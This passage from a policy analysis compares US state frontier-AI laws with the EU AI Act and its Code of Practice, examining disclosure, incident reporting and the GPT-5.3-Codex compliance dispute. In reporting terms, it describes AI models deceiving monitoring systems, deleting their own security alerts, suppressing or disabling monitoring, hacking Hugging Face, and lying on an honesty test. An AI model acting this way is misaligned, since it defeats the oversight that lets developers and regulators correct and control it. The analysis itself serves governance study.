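| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Every frontier developer; large ones add risk summaries | California 2026; New York and Illinois 2027 | The public | Public, with redactions |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers | California 2026; New York and Illinois 2027 | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's new office; Illinois's emergency agency | Confidential |
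| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | California 2026; New York and Illinois 2027 | The same three bodies, plus the Illinois Attorney General | Confidential, but the states publish anonymised totals |
| Make no materially false statements | Every frontier developer; for large ones, also about their frameworks | California 2026; New York and Illinois 2027 | None | Not applicable |
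| Protect whistleblowers | Every frontier developer; large ones add an anonymous channel | California 2026; Illinois 2027 | Safety staff | Reports to the state are confidential |
| File a disclosure statement | Large developers | New York and Illinois 2027 | New York's new office; Illinois's emergency agency | The states publish a list of filers |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | Illinois 2028 | The public, the emergency agency and the Attorney General | Public, with redactions |

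According to Wilson Sonsini, the only rules for frontier developers in Connecticut's broader 2026 AI law are comparable whistleblower protections, which use the same thresholds and ban retaliation from 1 October 2026.

### Are they a de facto national standard?

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and said the states were "beginning to create a de facto national framework", according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Vows to Sign AI Safety Bill* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population and about 40% of its AI market, WTOP News reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states' laws use the same core template, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

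OpenAI's description is mostly right for public documents, and the size of a state's market hardly matters. People in Texas can read a framework that a company publishes online to comply with California law, and everyone will be able to read the redacted reports from Illinois's audits once those begin. One state can therefore raise the minimum level of public disclosure for the whole country.

Developers owe confidential reports only to the state that requires them, so Texas has no right to see an incident report that a developer sends to California. California can forward reports to the federal government, and New York can share them with other government bodies, but neither has to. Enforcement is also limited to the states that passed the laws. Ohio's attorney general can't sue under any of the three laws and would have to find a violation of some other law.

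The differences between the three state laws create extra paperwork more than contradictory rules, so the complaint that they form a patchwork is fairly weak for now. Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. It must report to New York's office and to both Illinois recipients by noon on Thursday, but it has until 16 March to tell California. It can meet every deadline by reporting to all four by noon on Thursday. A company that follows the strictest version of each duty should likewise comply with all three laws. This could change if New York's office adds its own requirements, or if California updates its definitions and the other states don't.

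The evidence that companies supported these laws is much stronger than the evidence that they changed their policies because of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill, but Google, xAI and Meta didn't respond when Broadband Breakfast asked for their views. Shaw Local reports that industry lobbyists urged lawmakers to pursue a de facto national standard. The industry had a commercial reason to want one, since several similar laws with modest requirements are cheaper to follow than many different ones.

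Anthropic published separate compliance documents in response to the state laws. It and its main Western rivals also published fuller frameworks, but these are harder to attribute to the laws because European deadlines were approaching at the same time. The laws probably did more to make an existing industry practice compulsory than to change it.

Congress can also override state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, a company whose defence contract forbade it to disclose anything about a classified model could probably leave that model out of its transparency reports. Wilson Sonsini wrote in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, but the firm thought the Illinois act might be more open to challenge because it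 requires audits.

States have even less power over foreign developers. A Chinese company whose model was available in California might have the same duties as OpenAI, but the state would struggle to collect a penalty if the company had no staff or assets in the United States. States can't make treaties or control exports, so they would need the federal government's help to put more pressure on such a company.

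## What does EU law require, and what does the voluntary Code of Practice add?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to take safety measures that American state laws mostly just require them to describe. A company that offers one of the world's most capable models in Europe must test it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft, regardless of the company's own policies. The Act covers these duties in a few lines, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose whether to sign.

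### The binding duties

The lighter duties apply to every general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the Act's text as amended in July 2026, a provider must

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model enough to understand its capabilities and limitations;
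- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Only the summary of training content has to be public.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. They must maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

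The Act's recitals explain the law's purpose and add a little detail, but they don't create duties themselves. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model before first putting it on the market, and adversarial testing can be internal or external "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists the security threats to consider, including accidental leaks, theft and people getting around a model's safeguards.

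Words like "adequate" leave a lot of room for argument, and a provider doesn't need permission to release a model. But Article 55 still imposes duties of conduct. A company could follow its own safety policy fully and still break Article 55 because the policy was too weak. That isn't possible under the framework rules in California's SB 53.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate or fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. New models had to comply from the start, so The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) was wrong to tell readers that companies had until August 2026. During that year, the AI Office collected information and discussed compliance with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

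Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 111*. A model released in July 2025 therefore got two more years than one released a month later. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains, but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models started on schedule.

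### What signing the Code does

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, help providers comply with Article 53. The third, on safety and security, covers Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code met the requirements of both articles.

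After that opinion, a signatory could use its adherence to the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. But the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In theory, the Commission could find that a company had followed the whole Code and still broken the Act, though it would have some difficulty justifying that finding after calling the Code adequate. An official European technical standard would carry more weight, because a provider that met one would get a legal presumption that it complied with the duties the standard covered.

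A signatory that ignores part of the Code loses its easiest way of proving compliance, but it has not automatically broken the law. The Commission would still have to show that it failed to meet one of the underlying legal duties.

The practical benefits are probably the main reason to sign. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and will treat a company that hasn't implemented everything immediately as acting in good faith. Signatories can leave at any time. A revised Code applies to them only if they sign again, so nobody can impose a stricter version on them. The AI Office plans to review the text at least every two years.

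A company that doesn't sign the Code must report its own safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code's, which makes the Code the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

### Who signed, and who didn't

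*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as IBM, Aleph Alpha, LINAGORA and Pleias, have less reason to care about the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai were not on the list.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The company said when it signed that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta had signed nothing when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had announced in July 2025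 that it would stay out because the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Article 55 applies to any Meta model with systemic risk all the same.

### The safety chapter, step by step

The chapter's ten commitments start with a safety framework, as SB 53 does, but also specify a process that the company has to follow for each model.

A signatory to the Code must write a "state-of-the-art" framework that explains how it assesses risks, what level of risk it accepts, and which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model it covers, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

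At least once a year, the company must review whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, and must record any lapses and the reasons for them. The review would be valuable evidence for a regulator, but the chapter does not expressly require the company to send it to the AI Office without being asked.

**Identifying risks.** Every signatory has to consider four risks:

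- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and decide for itself which ones its model poses. It then writes scenarios describing how each risk could cause harm.

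The company analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or just a label such as "moderate", but the rules for the tests are more demanding. Testers must try as hard as a relevant attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

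Providers have the most discretion when deciding which risks are acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, the provider defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards.

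Suppose a company sets a tier at 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and its new model scores 54%. If the company thinks its testers could have missed up to 10 points of ability, it should assume the model may have reached the tier. This reasoning is sensible, but the company chose the test, the 60% threshold and the 10-point margin. The Code requires the company to justify these choices but does not specify what they should be.

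A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model. The Seoul commitments contain a similar promise. The Code has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it, although the Future of Life Institute reports that each has weakened its own pledge to pause unilaterally. They may not see a contradiction, because the Code concerns the risks "stemming from the model" and a company could argue that its model adds little to a danger that competitors have already created.

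**Safeguards and security.** The company chooses its own safeguards, but they must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough to withstand attempts to bypass them. For security, the Code requires the company to plan at least for insiders and for outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Insiders include senior managers, industrial spies and AI models themselves. On paper, this is stricter than the security standard that Anthropic amended in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders.

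An appendix lists specific security measures, such as encrypting model weights and using sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. Companies can replace these with other measures that achieve the same objectives. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

**The model report.** Before releasing a model, the company writes a Safety and Security Model Report. It has to contain

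- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- descriptions of the safeguards and their limitations;
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples are a good idea because they let officials see some of the raw evidence as well as the company's summary. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

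The deadline is much less demanding, since the company only has to send the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market. Officials may therefore have no chance to read it first. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Millions of people could use a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the test results. For its most capable models, a company must normally update the report at least every six months.

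The public sees less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

**External evaluation.** Independent outsiders must also test the model, with enough access, time and computing power to do it properly. They can't depend on the company financially or operationally. There are two exceptions:

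1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
2. The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

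The company decides whether either exception applies, but must justify its decision in the model report. A model that was already on the market when the chapter was published can serve as a reference model, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. This shouldn't help a company release a new frontier model, because the new model would presumably score higher than the older one on the benchmarks.

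After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including versions with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

**Allocating responsibility.** Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk within the company into overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. A company can satisfy this measure by following a model arrangement in the Code, in which the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. The arrangement doesn't give that executive a veto over releases.

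Companies must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for these roles, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The commitment has evidently been hard to interpret. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report with a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities, the area where it found that "the need for clarification is greatest".

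**Reporting incidents.** The Act requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. These run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and they also apply if the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
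| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days. The Commission has since published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

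### Does the Code go too far, or not far enough?

Meta has some basis for complaining that the Code exceeds the Act. Article 55 doesn't mention independent evaluators, forecasts of future capabilities, or a healthy risk culture. The recital on testing allows a company to rely on internal tests where appropriate, while the Code makes external tests the default. A company can decline to sign, but it will then have to explain any differences between its own measures and the Code's, so the extra requirements still affect it.

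However, almost any useful guidance on Article 55 would add to what is in the article. A duty to "assess and mitigate" risks means very little until someone decides what counts as an assessment. The Code also allows for the possibility that companies may find better methods, and a non-signatory can try to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta's objection would be stronger if the Commission treated every departure from the Code as a breach.

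The opposite criticism is that providers make too many of the important decisions. They set the risk tiers, choose the safety margin, and judge whether they can skip external evaluation. The AI Office may learn the results only after release. Two companies could follow the same process with the same model and reach different conclusions about whether it was safe to sell.

This seems the more serious problem. The Code regulates how a company reasons about risk much more than what it concludes, so a lot depends on whether officials are able and willing to challenge a bad justification. Even the requirement for measurable tiers may not have settled much, since in summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI, a signatory, to make its thresholds measurable. But the institute might define "measurable" more strictly than the Commission does, or OpenAI might have given the AI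 Office details that it didn't publish.

This flexibility is defensible. Nobody has a reliable method for calculating the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so a fixed limit could be arbitrary and soon out of date. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. It suggested that the chapter could influence expectations elsewhere as a minimum standard.

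### How this compares with California

The two systems cover many of the same subjects. The table shows what a large developer must do about each one if both laws apply to its model.

| Subject | EU AI Act (binding) | What the Code adds (voluntary) | California's SB 53 (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the model and test it adversarially | Use state-of-the-art methods and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Describe its approach and summarise the results |
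| Reducing risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable under its own criteria | Describe its approach to mitigations |
| Security | Maintain adequate cybersecurity | Protect against insiders and a defined level of outside attacker | Describe how it protects unreleased weights |
| Incidents | Report without undue delay | Send an initial report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
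| Safety documents | Give technical documentation to the AI Office on request | Send the AI Office an unredacted framework and model report | Publish a framework and transparency report, with redactions |
| Breaking its own framework | Not a breach in itself | Breaks a voluntary commitment | Breaks the law |

A developer that releases a model without any adversarial testing breaks the AI Act, whether or not it signed the Code. California could probably act only if the developer's framework had promised such tests or the developer had misled people about them.

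Suppose the developer tested the model thoroughly but without outside evaluators. In California, it would have to disclose this in its transparency report. In the EU, a signatory would have broken the Code unless an exception applied. A non-signatory such as Meta would have to convince the Commission that internal testing was enough.

California's SB 53 is stricter than the EU rules in a few respects. When a company ignores its own framework, the state Attorney General doesn't have to prove that its conduct was also inadequate by some general standard, but the European Commission does. The public can also read more under SB 53, whereas under the Code the fullest documents go to the regulator. SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which EU law mostly doesn't.

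## How much of compliance rests on what companies say about themselves?

To enforce any of these laws, officials need to know roughly six things about a frontier model: how much compute went into it, what it can do, how likely it is to cause a disaster, whether its safeguards are good enough, how the company uses it internally, and what has gone wrong so far. The developer learns nearly all of this first, and often nobody else learns it. The EU makes companies hand over more information than California or Illinois does, but its officials still rely mostly on what the companies write.

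### Six facts and where they come from

The table shows Illinois's rules as they will stand in 2028 and, for the EU, assumes that the developer has signed the Code of Practice. "Redacted" means the company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

| Fact | Who produces it | Who sees it in California | Who sees it in Illinois | Who sees it in the EU | Who else could test it |
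|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it | The Commission, above 10^25 FLOP | Perhaps a cloud provider |
| Capability level | The developer and any evaluators it invites | The public, in a redacted summary | The public, in a redacted summary | The AI Office, unredacted | Anyone, once the model is public |
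| Risk estimate | The developer | The public, in a redacted summary | The public, in a redacted summary | The AI Office, unredacted | Nobody directly; a reader can check the reasoning |
| Adequacy of safeguards | The developer and any evaluators it invites | The public, in a redacted summary | The public, in a redacted summary | The AI Office, unredacted | Anyone, for safeguards on the public model |
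| Internal use | The developer | The Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | The emergency agency, confidentially | Mostly nobody | Employees |
| Incidents | Usually the developer | The Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | The emergency agency and Attorney General, confidentially | The AI Office | Victims, employees and outside researchers |

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in March 2028, and the present rules haven't changed. Before training starts, it estimates the compute and notifies the Commission, but it doesn't have to notify either state.

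Once the model works, the company's engineers use it for four months to write code. If the company assesses the risks of this internal use, it sends both states a confidential summary. It tests the model for dangerous abilities and hires an outside firm to run more tests and attack the safeguards. Its own staff estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and an internal committee decides that the safeguards are sufficient. On release day the company sends the AI Office a full report and publishes a redacted summary. The two states receive only the redacted summary about the tests, the risk estimate and the committee's decision.

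In April the company discovers that an internal copy of the model has been deceiving its monitoring system. It decides this is a critical safety incident and reports it to both states. The Code's list of reportable incidents covers actual harm and security breaches, so the company might not have to tell the AI Office.

Each state has now received five of the six facts and Brussels has received four, all from the developer. An outside firm helped produce the evidence for two of the six, the model's capabilities and its safeguards, but the developer chose the firm and passed on its findings. The developer is the only source for the other four (compute, the risk estimate, internal use and the incident).

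Outsiders can check more after the release. Researchers can test the public version, an employee can report to the Attorney General, and Illinois's auditor can compare the company's published claims with its records. Government testers may also have examined the model before release, but only with the developer's agreement.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from members of the public.

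### What happens to confidential reports

Confidentiality limits checking even after a report reaches the state. California must restrict the internal-use summaries it receives to staff who have a specific need to see them. SB 53 expressly lets the state pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the internal-use summaries aren't on that list.

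Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find such restrictions confusing. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security threats, which states often lack the expertise and authority to handle. A state agency could receive a warning that it cannot evaluate and have no clear way to send it to anyone who can.

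Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring, possibly including the models. The same problem affects public reports. For one of its 2026 models, OpenAI published a summary of an internal report on its cyber safeguards and left out details that attackers could use. Its internal Safety Advisory Group relied on the fuller version when it found the safeguards sufficient, so outside readers can't tell whether the omitted details support or undermine that finding.

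### Companies interpret their own promises

SB 53's incentive to write vague commitments may already have influenced Anthropic. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the framework as much thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations for them.

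Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks breaches of AI companies' safety policies, so this is a critic's description. Anthropic may also have an innocent reason for having two documents, since it revises its voluntary policy often and must publish a justification for each material change to a legally binding framework.

Even a precise promise usually leaves the company to decide when it applies. In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so the release broke no California law. If it happened now, the state could sue, and the case would probably depend on whether xAI's rule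 had an unwritten exception for coding models.

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. It later said it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on 3.1 Pro, which is plausible, but only Google could confirm it.

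### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute of this kind began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it might remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards required by its own framework. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

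The clause at issue is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When a model reaches High for cybersecurity, one column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The column contains no condition about how independently the model can operate.

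Such a condition does appear in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk. That column describes models that could bypass sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI replied that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. It told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It had already set out its position in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions.

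Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the rule didn't look ambiguous to him. He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project similarly said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule first.

The critics have the better reading of the text, since a requirement with no stated condition normally applies without one. But OpenAI's reading has some support. The long-range autonomy row of a second table in the framework calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is also High in any main category, which suggests the company did have the combination in mind. Before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, listed misalignment safeguards among the things that a High cyber rating triggers, but added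 "probably".

Much depended on this interpretation because, if the clause applied, it is hard to see how OpenAI had satisfied it. The system card describes a system that monitored the company's internal use of Codex models only after the fact. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

Even on OpenAI's interpretation, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, along with the judgment of its own experts. The evidence in the system card points both ways:

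- CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks.
- OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations.

OpenAI handled this uncertainty inconsistently. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached High for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. It also lacked a reliable test for autonomy, but there it proceeded as if the ability were absent. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards on its own reading of the clause.

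The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguard in place, this time after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The state's November lawsuit does not settle the February dispute. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53, although the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

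OpenAI could lawfully have avoided the alleged breach by changing the clause before the release and publishing a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company pick its own safety plan and change it as needed. Changing the clause would have removed a safeguard, but the public would have known in advance.

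### The case for "trust but verify"

The strategy behind SB 53 comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's expert group wrote. Ziosi and her co-authors defend the strategy in their Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026. They start from an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they regulate AI too early, but the public may suffer serious harm if they wait. Disclosure is supposed to reduce the dilemma by giving legislators better evidence before they write stricter rules.

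Newsom had made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The California Assembly quotes his complaint that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also said the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The argument for letting companies decide the content of the rules is partly that developers employ many of the people who know how to test these models, and partly that the tests change quickly. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, between April 2025 and February 2026 OpenAI added a new kind of simulated cyberattack, rebuilt its set of hacking puzzles, and expanded the simulations three times. A statute that specified the April tests would have been out of date by the summer. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack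 of prescribed standards may be a strength for this reason.

Companies also disclose information that reflects badly on them. OpenAI reported that outside testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat one layer of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards and found six universal jailbreaks, methods that worked on every harmful request in a set of six. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another after about ten hours. In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. OpenAI judged that none of this was a reason to delay the release, but readers can dispute that judgment because the company published the findings.

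The February dispute itself counts in favour of disclosure. The Midas Project made its accusation by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published, without needing a leak or a subpoena.

Publication made the accusation possible, but nobody outside OpenAI could settle the questions that mattered for safety, which were whether the model had long-range autonomy and how well the company had contained it. "Trust but verify" requires a way to verify, and California has only begun to build one. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement* that the Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which should help the state ask better questions. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to make sure that the government receives enough information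 about serious incidents.

It is also too early to know whether the disclosures will improve later laws. California's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, and it will be anonymised. Legislators can then learn how many incidents the state reviewed, but they may not learn enough about any one of them to write a rule that would have prevented it.

### Why companies may not want to look

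The main objection is that the company deciding whether a model is safe enough also makes money by releasing it. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic described this conflict when he explained why the company had rewritten its scaling policy. Under the old version, he wrote, there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a capability could oblige the company to slow down. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky helped to design the policy, so his account is good evidence that the pressure exists, but it is weaker evidence of how the pressure affected decisions, since outsiders can't review them.

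Companies can also be selective about what they disclose. OpenAI promised in September 2026 to err on the side of transparency about rogue behaviour "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, the California Attorney General alleged that it had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and had refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. It told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, which included publishing independent reports, and that it would keep sharing information with his office. No court has tested either account. Reuters reports that other AI companies often disclosed similar breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

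A third difficulty is that companies measure the same danger in different ways, so their reports are hard to compare. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is currently about double the 2018–2024 rate. One of OpenAI's tests for its highest level is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. A company whose research had sped up threefold would be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of that one. (OpenAI's highest level also covers a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which might arrive sooner.)

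The companies' definitions needn't match the law's either. Under SB 53, catastrophic risks start at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The risk that a model could help someone kill 500 people would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many smaller harms, but its capability thresholds use the higher standard.

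Reporting duties can also discourage companies from investigating risks. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report the results of any risk assessment it does, but the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. California's rule on internal use has this weakness. A company that studies every quarter whether its models could sabotage its own research must send the state a summary each time, while a rival whose framework promises no such study may have nothing to send. If something goes wrong, the first company's summaries could show that it knew about the danger.

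Voluntary disclosure has a similar problem, because the companies that disclose the most get the most scrutiny. None of this proves that a developer has avoided an assessment for legal reasons, which would be very hard to detect from outside. Developers also have their own strong reasons to understand their models, especially those their staff use every day. The incentive to avoid assessments probably matters most in marginal cases, such as whether to run an expensive test whose result could only cause trouble.

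Some gaps in reporting have nothing to do with motive, because even an honest company can't report an incident that its own systems failed to record. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents in July. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

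Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by assessing less. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, to avoid punishing those that look hardest for problems, and would have them report periodically, which gives them less reason to rush tests before a launch. The EU already sets minimum requirements for assessing models on its market, but mostly not for models that companies keep in-house, where outsiders are least likely to notice a skipped test.

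## Did mandatory reporting capture the AI incidents of 2026?

Mandatory reporting mostly did not capture the AI incidents of 2026. AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems that year, and the public learned about the break-ins from the companies, their victims, journalists and researchers. California officials said the state's reporting rule didn't cover the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether the law required that. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the state may have received some that the public doesn't know about.

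### What happened in July

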